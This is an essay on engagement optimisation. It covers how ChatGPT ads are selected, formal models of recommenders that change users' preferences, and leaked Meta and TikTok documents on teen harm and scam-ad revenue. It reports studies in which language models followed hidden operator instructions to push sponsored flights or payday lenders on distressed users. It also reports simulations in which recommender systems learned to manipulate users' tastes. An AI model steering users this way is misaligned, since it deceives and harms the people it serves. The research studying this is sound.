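EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026) describes how ChatGPT ads are selected. Software turns the conversation into search queries and lists of numbers, and uses them to find possible ads. A language model suggests candidates based on the chat. Further checks cover relevance, likely engagement, budgets and policy, and an auction then determines the placement and price. A different model writes a neutral introduction to the ad. These steps all use models and code separate from those that write the answer.

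OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT: The Basics* describes a second-price auction weighted by relevance and suggests that advertisers start with a maximum bid of $3 to $5 per click. Advertisers can also describe the conversations where their products would fit.

OpenAI's user help page *Ads in ChatGPT* says that advertisers can't alter answers or see chats. ChatGPT has no access to the ads unless the user shares one with it. Ads appear only on the Free plan and the low-cost Go plan. OpenAI doesn't show them to accounts it identifies as belonging to under-18s, or near conversations about health or politics. Where personalisation is available and switched on, past chats and stored memories can influence which ads a person sees. Free users can remove ads by accepting fewer messages and features.

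Outside evidence supports the visible part of this separation. Communicate Online's *ChatGPT’s first Ads reveal who is seeing them* reports that Lurie, Encarnación, Friedler and Metaxa ran 91 artificial accounts through more than 127,000 conversations and collected 3,602 ads. The ads stood clearly apart from the answers. Accounts built to resemble people from poorer neighbourhoods saw more of them, with each extra $1,000 of median household income lowering the odds of an ad by 2%. If that held over a $50,000 difference, the richer account's odds would be a little over a third of the poorer one's. The researchers could not tell whether advertisers' choices, the content of the simulated chats or something else caused the difference.

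ChatGPT's matching of ads to prompts is still imperfect. For SE Ranking, a marketing software company, Deda (2026) tested 50,006 shopping-related prompts in *ChatGPT shows ads on 1 in 4 commercial queries*. Search Engine Land's *ChatGPT ads appear on 26% of commercial prompts* reports that about one ad in seven was effectively unrelated to the prompt. For example, a question about a newspaper subscription brought up an ad for an electricity supplier.

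Separate code for ads and answers can stop an advertiser from buying a favourable answer, but the company can still design the assistant so that people have more conversations in which ads will sell. Fewer's *Advertising Will Change AI* argues that advertisers become a second customer, whose money pulls the developer away from users' needs. In its stated principles, OpenAI rejects this and promises not to optimise for time spent, but outsiders can't check from the ads alone whether it keeps that promise.

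#### What happens when the assistant is asked to sell

Some researchers are working on placing ads inside language models' answers. *Ad Insertion in LLM-Generated Responses* (2026) proposes an auction for such ads that aims to maximise "social welfare", defined as the combined benefit to advertisers and the platform. This definition excludes the benefit to users, although the paper separately calls for ads that fit the conversation and do not deceive.

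*Ads in AI Chatbots?* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 23 language models as travel assistants. The operator's instructions, which a user would not see, encouraged the model to favour certain airlines without requiring it. The model had to recommend either a sponsored flight or a comparable one at little more than half the price. Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the sponsored flight more than half the time. Rates ranged from 83% for Grok 4.1 Fast to 28% for Claude 4.5 Opus. On average, models recommended the sponsored flight to 64% of users who seemed well off and 49% of those who seemed poor.

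*Just Ask for a Table* (Maier, Sopa and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up, found similar behaviour in ten openly available models and two older OpenAI models. It also repeated a harsher test, in which the operator told the assistant to promote payday lenders and the user described being in financial distress. The two OpenAI models mentioned a lender or payday loans in all 200 trials, and the other ten did so in 96% of theirs. These mentions were counted by keyword search, which could include warnings against such loans, but a check of 30 replies suggested this was rare.

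These experiments show what models do when an operator asks them to favour sponsors, which OpenAI says it doesn't do in ChatGPT. They don't measure how any assistant now on sale behaves, and newer models may behave differently. But they show why it matters to keep advertising separate from answers, since a mild instruction was often enough to make a model act against the user's interests.

Users who suspect bias in flight recommendations can ask for a neutral comparison table first, though many won't think to. When Maier and colleagues had the user do this, the ten open models' rate of sponsored recommendations fell from 46.9% to 1.0%. In *GenAI Advertising*, Tang, Sun and colleagues (2024) built a chatbot that worked personalised ads into its replies and tested it with 179 people. Participants struggled to notice the ads and rated replies with unlabelled ads more highly than replies without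 ads. When the chatbot disclosed the ads, people found them manipulative.

User ratings could therefore favour the hidden ads, and sales figures wouldn't necessarily correct that bias. *TourMart* (2026), a study of AI travel agents, points out that an A/B test records a booking the same way whether the assistant found the traveller a better hotel or steered them to a worse one that pays more commission.

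## Formal models of when optimisation harms the user

Engagement records don't show whether users benefited, so economists and computer scientists have built mathematical models to work out when raising engagement would leave users worse off. A model can show that a harm follows from its assumptions, but not how often those assumptions hold on a real platform.

### A user who can't stop

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, compare a platform to the host of a party. A guest empties a bowl of potato chips and the host kindly refills it, though the guest hopes someone will take it away. The platform in their model likewise wants its users to be happy, but it can observe only how long they stay.

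Kleinberg and colleagues model a user with an impulsive side and a deliberate side, and treat the deliberate side's preferences as what the user really wants. If an item appeals to the impulsive side, the user goes on to the next one without thinking. Otherwise the deliberate side decides whether to leave. It also decides whether to open the app, knowing how visits usually turn out.

Four quantities describe a visit:

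- v is the average value of an item while the deliberate side is still interested.
- W is the value of whatever else the user could do in that time.
- q is the chance, after each item, that the deliberate side wants another.
- p is the chance that an item hooks the impulsive side. The authors call this "moreishness".

While the deliberate side is interested, the user gains v − W per item, for an average of 1/(1 − q) items. After that, the user gets nothing from the items and loses W on each one, but the impulsive side carries on for another p/(1 − p) items on average. The expected length of the visit, T, and its expected net benefit, S, are therefore:

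T = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

S = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

If S would be negative, the user stays away and both are zero.

Suppose each video lasts a minute, a minute spent elsewhere is worth 1 unit, a video is worth 1.5 units, and q is 0.9. The user wants ten videos on average. This is what happens as the videos become more moreish:

| Chance that a video hooks the user (p) | Videos watched (T) | Net benefit (S) |
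|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 5 |
| 0.50 | 11 | 4 |
| 0.75 | 13 | 2 |
| 0.80 | 14 | 1 |
| 0.83 (exactly 5/6) | 15 | 0 |
| 0.85 | 0 | 0 (stays away) |

The company sees visits grow by half, and then the user quits. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that if only moreishness varies, the level that produces the longest visits always leaves the user with exactly zero net benefit. Real users would quit at different levels, so a company would probably see departures rise slowly instead of all at once.

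The company could also have reached 14 videos by making them interesting for longer. With p at zero and q at about 0.93, the user watches 14 videos and gains 7 units instead of 1. The company can't tell from visit length alone which of these it has done.

Moreish videos can be good for the user, because they are often more enjoyable too. Suppose that v rises by 0.4 units as p goes from 0 to 1. The net benefit then peaks at 6 units, when p is 0.5 and the user watches 11 videos. Visit length peaks at about 18.6 videos, where the benefit is back to zero. Longer visits therefore indicate a greater benefit only up to 11 videos, and beyond that the benefit falls as visits lengthen.

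Kleinberg and colleagues also show that maximising engagement is nearly harmless when no item is very moreish and all items are of roughly equal value. The second condition matters because a service can waste time without hooking anyone, for example by offering a long series of instructional videos where one short video would do. A company could find out which situation it is in by surveying people after visits of different lengths. If satisfaction rises with the length of the visit at first and then falls, its items are probably both valuable and moreish.

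The model can describe only limited harm because the deliberate side has accurate foresight. Anyone who would lose on average by using the app stays away, so the worst outcome is that the app takes up a lot of time and does no good. People who misjudge their own habits, or who stay because their friends are there, could do worse. The model also leaves out any effect of using the app on later tastes. Its measure of harm assumes that the deliberate side is right about what is good for the person, but that side may disapprove of an evening of silly videos that the person badly needed.

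### What the objective leaves out

The company in that model measures one thing and hopes it stands for everything else. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) studies an objective that omits some of what people value. In its model, a person cares about several features of the world and always prefers more of each, but limited resources, such as screen space and attention, force trade-offs between them. The person gives a machine an objective that covers only some of these features, and the machine maximises it.

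One of their examples is a feed whose designer values ad revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the wellbeing of the community. The total value is the sum of the four scores. To represent scarcity, the squares of the scores can add up to at most 100, so each extra point costs more than the last. Revenue is easy to measure, engagement quality and diversity are harder, and community wellbeing is hardest of all. The designer puts only revenue and engagement quality in the objective. With made-up starting scores, and zero as the lowest possible score, the feed could develop like this:

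| Stage | Revenue | Engagement quality | Diversity | Community wellbeing | Objective | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Midway | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| End | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The objective rises throughout. Total value also rises at first, because small losses of diversity and wellbeing produce large gains in the two neglected features, but it then falls below its starting level. A designer who checked the results midway would reasonably conclude that the objective was working.

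The proof that omitted features end up at their lowest level is by contradiction. Suppose the machine has reached its final state and diversity, an omitted feature, is still above its lowest level. Reducing diversity slightly would free resources for slightly more revenue, which would raise the objective, so this state can't be final.

This outcome can be tolerable. In the table the final loss is only 1.9 points, and a feed that started out worse could have ended up better than it began. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's main theorem describes a more severe outcome. It gives conditions under which total value eventually falls below any given level, whichever features the objective includes and however the machine pursues it. One condition is that moving far enough in any direction makes the world either impossible or undesirable, which is usually true when each feature has diminishing returns.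 The other is that at least one omitted feature can become bad enough. For example, a user's health can become very bad, though the harm from a repetitive feed may be limited.

The values in the theorem are the designer's. If a company cares only about revenue, an objective of maximising revenue leaves out nothing the company values, and any harm to users comes from a conflict of interest rather than a mistake in the objective.

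Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell examine two remedies. The first is for the machine to hold constant every feature that its objective omits. Any gain in the objective would then be a real gain, but nobody knows how to list all those features. The second is for people to keep revising the objective so that it covers whatever currently matters most at the margin. This guarantees improvement as long as the machine wastes nothing and changes the world slowly enough for people to keep up.

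Large platforms revise their objectives, as X does with its weights. But this remedy works only if the people revising them can see what has got worse, and the usual A/B tests can miss it.

### Systems that gain by changing the user

Both of these models take the user's tastes as fixed. Suppose instead that a woman clicks on 30% of the travel videos in her feed and 10% of the videos about celebrity feuds. After three feud videos she knows who everyone is, and from then on she clicks on 60% of such videos.

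A system that picks the video the user is most likely to click next will always choose travel, and will get 3 clicks on average over ten videos. A system that maximises clicks over all ten will choose feuds, and will get on average 0.3 clicks from the first three videos and 4.2 from the other seven, or 4.5 in total. Feuds get more clicks than travel whenever the total is taken over more than five videos.

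Engineers can build the second system with reinforcement learning, in which software tries sequences of actions and learns which earn the most reward overall. Nobody has to program it to change her tastes. Sequences that start with feuds collect more clicks, so training favours them.

The next-click system has no such incentive within a single step, because a change in her tastes can only affect later clicks. It can still change her tastes by accident. If she had clicked on 35% of feud videos at the start, it would have shown her those and hooked her.

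Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, compared the two approaches on simulated users. These users drift towards tastes that the feed satisfies easily. Users with certain tastes also choose less randomly, which lets a system get more engagement from them. The researchers scored each system by the tastes users had at the time, by the tastes they started with, and by the tastes they would have developed with a feed of random items:

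| System | Tastes at the time | Starting tastes | Tastes after a random feed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next step only | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Planning ahead | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Planning ahead, with a penalty for changing tastes | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

Planning ahead raised engagement by 31%, but the recommendations became worthless by the users' original standards. The next-step system shifted users' standards in the same direction, but by less. The penalty largely prevented these shifts, but engagement was 30% lower than with the planning system, which would be expensive for a company that sells advertising.

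Carroll and colleagues deliberately chose a setting that would reward manipulation, and they write that its extent in practice "has yet to be measured". Their standard for harmful change is also debatable, since the penalty could count against a system whose good recommendations led someone to love opera. They accept that the method will penalise some harmless changes because they consider this safer than penalising none.

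Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, distinguish accidental influence on users from influence that training rewards. They compare a trained system with the one the same training would have produced if recommendations had no effect on users' later preferences. If the two would ever recommend different things, the real system exploits "user tampering".

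Kasirzadeh and Evans then trained a system on five simulated users, who each received 30 recommendations from left-wing, centrist or right-wing sources. A "strong left" user, for instance, began with a 40% chance of clicking on left-wing items and a 10% chance each for centrist and right-wing items. Drawing on field research, they designed the simulation so that showing partisans material from the opposing side made them more likely to click on material from their own.

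With left-wing users, the system spent most of the first quarter of the session inferring their politics. It then showed them mainly right-wing items, which they rarely clicked, and in the second half it switched to left-wing items, which they now clicked more often. It did the reverse with right-wing users. Centrists didn't react to opposing material in this way, and the system showed them items they liked.

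A crude alternative performed about as well. It recommended ten items at random and then stuck with whichever source had done best. Kasirzadeh and Evans find it worrying that training repeatedly produced the manipulative strategy even though a safer one was available. The result also suggests that, in a case like this, a company could rule out manipulation with little loss of performance. We can infer little from either conclusion about a real feed, which has millions of items and users whose opinions also change for reasons outside the app.

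#### Hidden incentives

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) shows why avoiding reinforcement learning and predicting one click at a time can fail to protect users. The paper calls an incentive "hidden" if it exists but the learning method doesn't respond to it. A next-click predictor would do better if its users were easier to predict, but its training doesn't reward it for making them so.

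A second layer of training can reveal the incentive to change users. Krueger and colleagues trained a population of predictors and regularly replaced the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Each predictor still learned only from the current step, but one whose earlier choices had happened to make its users easier to predict scored better later and was more likely to be copied.

In the simulated news service, the second layer made predictions more accurate and made both users' interests and the mix of users change faster. The mix matters because a system can make its audience more predictable by driving unpredictable people away, without changing anyone's mind. Here too, users changed by design, since seeing an article on a topic always increased their interest in it. The extra change appeared only among predictors with an accuracy above 60%. The proposed fix, which moves predictors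 between separate groups of users so that none benefits from its own influence, worked in simpler tests but not in this one.

Setting a system to ignore future rewards wasn't fully reliable either. In one of the simpler tests, a standard learning method with this setting still gave up immediate reward for later reward in three of five runs. Its successive actions were so similar that it failed to distinguish the previous action's reward from the current one's.

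A/B testing could act as a second layer of this kind. Each version of a feed may predict only single clicks, but the company keeps the version with the best engagement and retention after two weeks. If one version happens to make people more interested in feuds within that time, the company is more likely to keep it. This extends the argument of Krueger and colleagues, who didn't simulate A/B tests.

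Optimising for the long term can also protect users. In a year-long test, Facebook found that sending more notifications raised engagement at first but eventually lowered it. A company that looked only at the first few weeks would have kept sending the extra notifications.

### Do feeds make people more predictable?

Stuart Russell's claim is stronger than anything in these simulations. In a passage from *Human Compatible* quoted in the forum post *Is there evidence that recommender systems are changing*, he argues that the way to maximise clicks is to "change the user's preferences so that they become more predictable", rather than to show people what they like. He adds that people with more extreme political views tend to click more predictably.

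A recommendation system can learn to increase clicks by changing users' tastes only if four conditions hold. Its recommendations have to change people's tastes, and the changed people have to click more. The company's training or testing also has to reward those later clicks, and the system needs enough data to find a strategy that works. The simulations assume the first two conditions and show that, once those hold, ordinary learning methods can find the strategy without anyone intending it.

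Predictability is also different from clicks, since a user who never clicks on anything is perfectly predictable but earns the company nothing. Krueger and colleagues rewarded the algorithm for accurate prediction, while Kasirzadeh and Evans rewarded it for clicks. Carroll and colleagues linked the two by assuming that less random users are more engaged. That assumption may be true of political partisans, but it isn't true of everyone.

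*Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2023), by the Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, gives a modest account of what real feeds do. Narayanan argues that feeds mostly rank posts by how likely a user is to engage with each one, because companies have no good way to connect a single recommendation with its long-term effects. The algorithms find patterns in behaviour but have no built-in theory of how to influence anyone. They also predict individual behaviour badly; people, Narayanan writes, are "just not that predictable". On most platforms, users engage with fewer than 1% of the posts recommended to them, and even on TikTok the figure is only a little over 5%.

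These figures are strong evidence against the idea that feeds have made people's clicks predictable, but they don't rule out a smaller effect. If a feed raised a user's engagement rate from 0.8% to 0.9%, that user would still look unpredictable, but the company would get an eighth more engagement from them. Narayanan also thinks recommendation algorithms are most powerful, and sometimes dangerous, in aggregate. However, platforms deliberately mix in unfamiliar topics to find out what people like, which works against narrowing their tastes.

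The industry is also increasingly doing more than ranking one post at a time. Carroll and colleagues cite work by YouTube and Meta on reinforcement learning for recommendations. Kuaishou's system learns from scores for whole lists of videos, so it has some room to choose an early video for its effect on later ones. Even a system that predicts only one step can gain from changing the user if that step is long enough, as with the live-streaming service that allows 14 days for delayed actions.

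None of this shows that any company's feed has learned to make its users more predictable. To show that, researchers would have to randomly assign people to systems that optimise only for the next click or systems that also optimise for later clicks, then track their tastes for months. Evidence that people's tastes narrowed while they used an app would not be enough, because their tastes might have narrowed anyway, and even a system that optimises only for the next click can narrow them by accident.

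## What company records show

Formal models show how a company's objective can rise while its users end up worse off. Internal documents can show whether employees noticed this happening and what managers did about it. Most of these documents became public through leaks and lawsuits, so people usually quote passages that someone selected to support an argument.

Even a complete set of company records would be better evidence of what the company knew than of how much harm its product did. If a manager reads in a memo that a feature keeps teenagers awake and decides not to remove it, the records prove that the manager knew of the concern and accepted the risk. They may not show how many teenagers lost sleep because of the feature, since the research behind the memo may be a survey of a hundred people with no comparison group.

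Frances Haugen, a former product manager at Facebook (now Meta), disclosed the best-known collection of company documents in 2021. Harvard received more than 800 of them, as about 20,000 images, and opened a searchable archive in October 2023, according to The Journalist's Resource. Many are conversations from the company's internal discussion board, as New America's *Meta's Missteps* explains, so a quotation may be a team's finding or one employee's opinion. Monika Bickert, Facebook's head of global policy management, gave the company's general reply: "We do not and we have not prioritized engagement over safety" (Fortune, 2021).

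### Facebook's "meaningful social interactions"

In January 2018, Mark Zuckerberg announced that Facebook's feed would favour exchanges between friends and family over passive watching, which research had linked to lower wellbeing. He expected time spent on Facebook to fall but said the change would be good for the business in the long run. *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021) reports from internal memos that the company had a more urgent motive, because comments, likes and reshares had declined through 2017 and staff feared that people might eventually stop using Facebook.

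Facebook scored the interactions a post produced. A like earned 1 point, an emoji reaction or a reshare without text earned 5, and a significant comment or a reshare with text earned 30. These points were then multiplied according to whether the people involved were friends, members of the same group or strangers. One BuzzFeed post, about things "almost all white people are guilty of saying", drew 16,000 comments, many from people arguing about race. If all the comments counted as significant, they earned as many points as 480,000 likes before the multipliers.

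Time spent fell, as Zuckerberg had predicted. Tests in August 2018 showed that the change had slowed the decline in comments and mostly improved the number of people using Facebook each day. But when data scientists repeatedly surveyed users that summer, many thought their feeds had got worse.

BuzzFeed's chief executive, Jonah Peretti, complained to Facebook that autumn that the new ranking rewarded divisive posts. Peretti had an interest in the matter because his company depended on Facebook for traffic, but Facebook's own researchers reached a similar view. In an April 2019 report, two of them described a Polish political party whose social media team estimated that the change had raised the negative share of its posts from 50% to 80%. The estimate is the party's own, and parties have other reasons to attack each other, but it illustrates how creators adapt to a new formula, which an ordinary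 A/B test would not detect.

Staff proposed fixes, including reducing "downstream MSI" (meaningful social interactions), a part of the formula that raised a post if the system predicted comments and shares further along a chain of reshares. In early tests, reducing it for civic and health topics cut the spread of false content, and Facebook made that change in spring 2020. Anna Stepanov, who led the team working on the problem, then asked Zuckerberg to extend the change. She wrote in a memo that April that he was open to testing it, but "We wouldn't launch if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact". Facebook would therefore judge a proposal to correct the MSI objective by its effect on MSI.

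Lars Backstrom, a Facebook vice-president of engineering, replied that people will exploit any optimisation and that the company employs a team to limit the damage. Spokesman Andy Stone said that partisan divisions had been growing for decades before Facebook existed. In August 2021, the company said it was expanding tests that put less weight on predicted comments and shares for political posts.

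*Five points for anger, one for a 'like'* (Merril and Oremus, 2021) reports that from 2017, Facebook gave emoji reactions such as "love", "wow" and "angry" five times the weight of a like. Nieman Lab (2021) reports that an employee had asked whether this would favour controversial posts. In 2019, data scientists confirmed that posts drawing angry reactions were disproportionately likely to include misinformation and low-quality news. When Facebook eventually set the weight of "angry" to zero, users saw less misinformation and less graphic violence, and were just as active as before.

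The Cato Institute objects that Facebook boosted all emoji reactions equally and that people used "love" 25 to 30 times as often as "angry", so "love" reactions boosted posts far more in total. But the formula still promoted posts that made people angry, and the feed improved when it stopped doing so.

The weight on angry reactions looks like a mistake in the objective, because removing it helped users without measurably harming the company. Downstream MSI is closer to a conflict of interest between the company and its users, because Zuckerberg had heard the case for reducing it and would accept the change only if engagement did not fall.

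### What Instagram asked teenagers

Instagram researchers wrote on a 2019 slide, "We make body image issues worse for one in three teen girls." *Facebook Knows Instagram Is Toxic for Teen Girls, Company Documents Show* (Wells, Horwitz and Seetharaman, 2021) made this the most quoted line in the Haugen papers.

Facebook's head of research points out in *What Our Research Really Says About Teen Well-Being and Instagram* (Raychoudhury, 2021) that the third in the slide's headline refers only to girls who had already reported body image issues, a condition the headline leaves out. Of these girls, 22% said Instagram made them feel better about the issue and 45.5% said it made no difference. On the other 11 issues in the survey, more girls said that Instagram helped than that it hurt. Among those who had felt lonely, for example, 51% said it made things better and 13% said it made things worse.

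Facebook's *Instagram Teen Annotated Research Deck 1* notes that fewer than 150 teenage girls across six countries answered the questions about body image. With 150 answers, chance alone could move a figure of one third by about eight percentage points either way.

Another presentation reported that, among teenagers with suicidal thoughts, 13% in Britain and 6% in the United States traced them to Instagram. Raychoudhury replied that this was about 1% of all the teenagers surveyed. Both figures are accurate. The survey covered 1,296 Americans and 1,309 Britons, so 1% is roughly 26 people. Their beliefs about where their suicidal thoughts began can't support an estimate for all teenage users, such as 220,000 Americans, which would be 1% of the 22 million American teenagers who then logged in each day.

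Raychoudhury's defence, like the slide, relies on teenagers' opinions of what Instagram did to them. Facebook states in its notes that the methods were "not appropriate for studying causality", so the survey can't show that Instagram worsened body image or that it relieved loneliness. Meta later studied people who deactivated their accounts, which is a better way to test for cause and effect.

Some less famous findings bear more directly on the conflict over users' time. Teenagers regularly told Instagram's researchers that they wanted to use the app less but lacked the self-control. A research manager wrote that teenagers "often feel 'addicted'" and unable to stop.

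Instagram also tested hiding the number of likes on posts, in a trial called Project Daisy, after teenagers in focus groups said the counts made them anxious. Employees told Zuckerberg in 2020 that they had seen no change in overall measures of wellbeing. Facebook still introduced the option to hide likes in May 2021, after executives argued that the press and parents would see it as a sign that Instagram cared about its users. Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, publicly acknowledged at the time that it did little to change how people felt.

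### Meta's records in court

In August 2026, the New Mexico First Judicial District Court found that Meta had contributed to a public nuisance. The court cited documents from as late as 2023. Several witnesses described an internal report showing that Meta knew as early as 2018 that autoplay, endless scroll, low-value notifications and count updates were "addictive-like".

A May 2020 presentation called "Teen Fundamentals" drew on neuroscience and nearly 80 of Meta's own product studies. It described the teenage brain as "usually about 80% mature", a crude measure, with the remaining development in the frontal cortex, which handles judgement, planning and foresight. It concluded that teenagers' attraction to novelty and reward left them "very vulnerable". The presentation also contained the graphic that linked fewer notifications to less time spent, so anyone who read all of it would have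 learned that teenagers find it hard to stop and that notifications bring them back.

The August 2022 presentation that estimated late-night use at 7.4% of Instagram's weekly teenage users also reported that 18.3% showed "behaviors associated with problematic use". The judgment doesn't define those behaviours or give a sample size. The behaviours are warning signs, so the figure isn't a rate of addiction, but Meta's staff evidently thought them common enough to measure.

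In June 2023, Meta researchers reported that the youngest users were the most likely to feel that the app interfered with their lives. They also wrote that teenagers had "worse integrity experiences than adults". In the industry, "integrity" means protection from harmful content and conduct. The researchers added that "Teen ranking is especially driven by engagement terms", which would mean that predictions of clicks, viewing time and other engagement had more weight in the scoring formula for teenagers than for adults. The judgment doesn't give the weights. Arvind Narayanan, an expert witness on these algorithms, said that Meta commonly relied on very short experiments and could instead measure long-term value to users.

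Some records concern the recommendation of minors' accounts to adults. In a June 2019 document, staff reported that teenagers made up 26% of the accounts that Instagram recommended to "groomers", adults who gain a child's trust in order to abuse them. Tests showed that anyone who followed minors' accounts would be shown similar accounts and photos of teenagers. In an October 2020 chat, an employee blamed Facebook's "People You May Know" feature for 80% of the adult–minor connections that broke the rules.

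This could happen without anyone intending it, because software that finds accounts similar to those a person already follows will do the same for a predator as for any other user. The judgment gives no matching figure for ordinary adults, so it is unclear how much the predators' own behaviour raised the 26% figure, and the 80% figure comes from a single chat message. The documents are still hard to dispute as evidence that Meta knew of the problem by 2019.

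Meta called experts who testified that research had not definitively shown that social media harms mental health. The judge found their approach too restrictive. But he accepted that Meta's services benefit many people, that other companies share responsibility, and that Meta had made "significant improvements" to its protections for adolescents during the case. Its accounts for teenagers now have extra safety settings, so documents from 2019 or 2020 don't describe the current product.

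More records emerged in other trials in 2026. *'Profits won.' The child safety trial against Meta kicks off* (Ruwitch, 2026) reports that a lawyer for four states quoted a 2016 email describing the "overall company goal" for Instagram as "teen time spent". The lawyer also cited an internal study, "Long Term Retention: The Young Ones Are The Best Ones", which concluded that people who joined earlier were more likely to stay and bring in revenue. Meta called the states' claims unsubstantiated and pointed to its privacy settings and a one-hour reminder to close Instagram. A lawyer's opening statement is advocacy, but a company goal is more revealing than a worried employee's remark, such as the Instagram employee's message "We're basically pushers", which Common Dreams (2026) quotes from a trial in Los Angeles. Zuckerberg told that court that Instagram was "a good thing that has value in people's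 lives".

### TikTok and YouTube

TikTok's internal research became public partly by accident. When Kentucky sued the company in October 2024, officials redacted the confidential passages so poorly that a reporter could read all of them by pasting the text into a new document (Louisville Public Media, 2024).

The passage that attracted most attention was about the "habit moment", which KSL's *TikTok was aware of risks kids and teens face on its platform* describes as TikTok's term for the point at which a new user has watched 260 videos within a week of joining. Kentucky's investigators noted that a video can last only eight seconds, so a user could watch 260 in under 35 minutes. They concluded that an average user is "likely to become addicted" at that point, according to OPB's *States probed TikTok for years* (2024).

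The state chose the word "addicted"; the company was studying what made people come back. People who watch 260 videos in their first week may be the ones who like TikTok most, so the number could predict who will stay even if watching the videos did not make anyone more likely to return.

TikTok staff wrote that "compulsive usage on TikTok is rampant" and that young users have little ability to regulate themselves, according to the Nebraska Attorney General, who also sued the company. They noted that compulsive use "correlates with a slew of negative mental health effects", though a correlation doesn't show which causes which. OPB's *Shocking revelations about teens in redacted TikTok documents* (2024) reports that the company adjusted its algorithm to reduce the visibility of people it judged unattractive.

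TikTok's documents on screen time show most clearly what managers wanted. The company tested a prompt that appeared by default after 60 minutes of use in a day. Teenagers' average use fell from 108.5 minutes a day to 107, or by 1.4%. ABC News' *TikTok was aware of risks kids and teens face on its platform* reports Kentucky's claims that an executive had approved the prompt on condition that it had minimal impact on "core metrics", and that the company planned to "revisit the design" if teenagers' use fell by more than 10%. According to Michigan Public (2024), a project manager described the goal as "improving public trust in the TikTok platform via media coverage".

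TikTok told the broadcaster NPR that the complaint picked misleading quotations and took outdated documents out of context.

The evidence about YouTube is much thinner. Common Dreams says an undated strategy memo about winning teenagers by bringing them in as "tweens" came from YouTube, but this is unconfirmed, and the memo is a poor basis for any conclusion. YouTube's clearest admission is still the one its engineers published in 2016 about clicks and misleading titles.

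### Meta's revenue from scam advertising

A newer set of leaked documents concerns advertising. The Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters* reproduces a series of articles that Reuters published about them in late 2025. In late 2024, Meta projected that ads for scams and banned goods would bring in 10.1% of that year's revenue, or about $16 billion. Staff estimated users saw 15 billion "higher risk" scam ads a day, which earned about $7 billion a year. Stone, the Meta spokesman, called the 10.1% "rough and overly-inclusive" because it counted many legitimate ads. He said the true figure was lower but declined to give it.

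Meta banned an advertiser only when its systems estimated at least a 95% chance of fraud. If these estimates are accurate, 90 of every 100 advertisers rated 90% likely to be frauds are frauds, but none of the 100 is banned. A lower threshold would ban more frauds but also more honest businesses, so the threshold reflects a judgment about whether it is worse to keep a fraud or ban an honest business.

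Suspected scam advertisers below the threshold faced "penalty bids", which made them pay more to win an auction, as in the example of the two joint creams. Reuters reports that Meta expected to sell fewer scam ads but earn more from each, offsetting some of the lost revenue. According to Stone, tests showed a fall in scam reports and a slight fall in total ad revenue, which suggests that the penalties stopped some ads. Users who clicked on a scam ad were likely to see more of them, because the system treated the click as a sign of interest.

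Managers also barred the team that vetted advertisers from taking measures that would cost more than 0.15% of revenue, about $135 million over the first half of 2025, according to a February 2025 document. That was about 4% of the $3.5 billion Meta was earning every six months from the scam ads with the greatest legal risk. Stone said the figure came from a revenue projection and was not a hard limit. Meta's targets give his account some support, because the company planned to cut the share of revenue from scams and other banned ads from 10.1% to 7.3% by the end of 2025. That would be a far larger loss than 0.15%, although other teams may have been expected to deliver most of the cut.

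Staff expected fines of up to $1 billion over scam ads. According to a November 2024 document, the $3.5 billion in income almost certainly exceeded the cost of any regulatory settlement, and leaders had decided to act only in response to impending regulation. Stone denied that this was company policy. He said that user reports of scam ads had fallen by 58% in 18 months and that Meta had removed more than 134 million scam ads so far in 2025.

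In 2024, about 19% of Meta's $18 billion in revenue from Chinese advertisers came from scams and other prohibited ads. A dedicated team cut this to 9% in the second half of the year. The team then had to pause its work following an "Integrity Strategy pivot and follow-up from Zuck", according to a document, and Meta later disbanded it. By mid-2025 the share had risen back to 16%. Stone said that the team was always temporary, and that Zuckerberg had not ordered its closure but had told staff to redouble their efforts worldwide.

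Horwitz, one of the two reporters, also tested the system by buying ads that offered a 10% weekly return. Within a few minutes, Meta's automated tools proposed ten variations. One began "Tired of living paycheck to paycheck?" and promised a steady income from a "proven system", although Horwitz had supplied no such system.

Checking every advertiser's identity would make it harder for banned scammers to return under new names. Staff estimated that this would cost about $2 billion to introduce and reduce revenue by up to 4.8% through lost ads, and Meta decided to do it only where the law required. Stone said that verified advertisers already provided 70% of revenue and that verification was "not a silver bullet". In Taiwan and Singapore, which require it, Meta's tests found that scam ads fell by as much as 29%. But Meta's system then showed the blocked ads more often in other countries, which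 recovered much of the revenue. A March 2025 document on Taiwan recorded this shift and noted that harm would shift as well.

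## Experiments that change what the feed shows

A company's records can show what its staff believed about a feed, but measuring the feed's effect on people requires giving similar people different feeds and comparing the outcomes. Platforms do this constantly in A/B tests but publish few of the results. Outside researchers have occasionally persuaded a platform to cooperate. More often, they pay people to change a setting or install a browser extension that hides or rearranges posts on their own computers.

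The usual comparison is a chronological feed, which shows posts from the accounts a person follows, newest first. It is a convenient baseline because it involves no predictions, but it favours whoever posts most often and can bury a friend's news under twenty updates from a sports site.

Most of the effects are small. Researchers report them in standard deviations, which measure how widely people's answers are spread. A change of 0.1 standard deviations would move someone from the middle of a group to ahead of about 54% of it.

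### What engagement ranking selects

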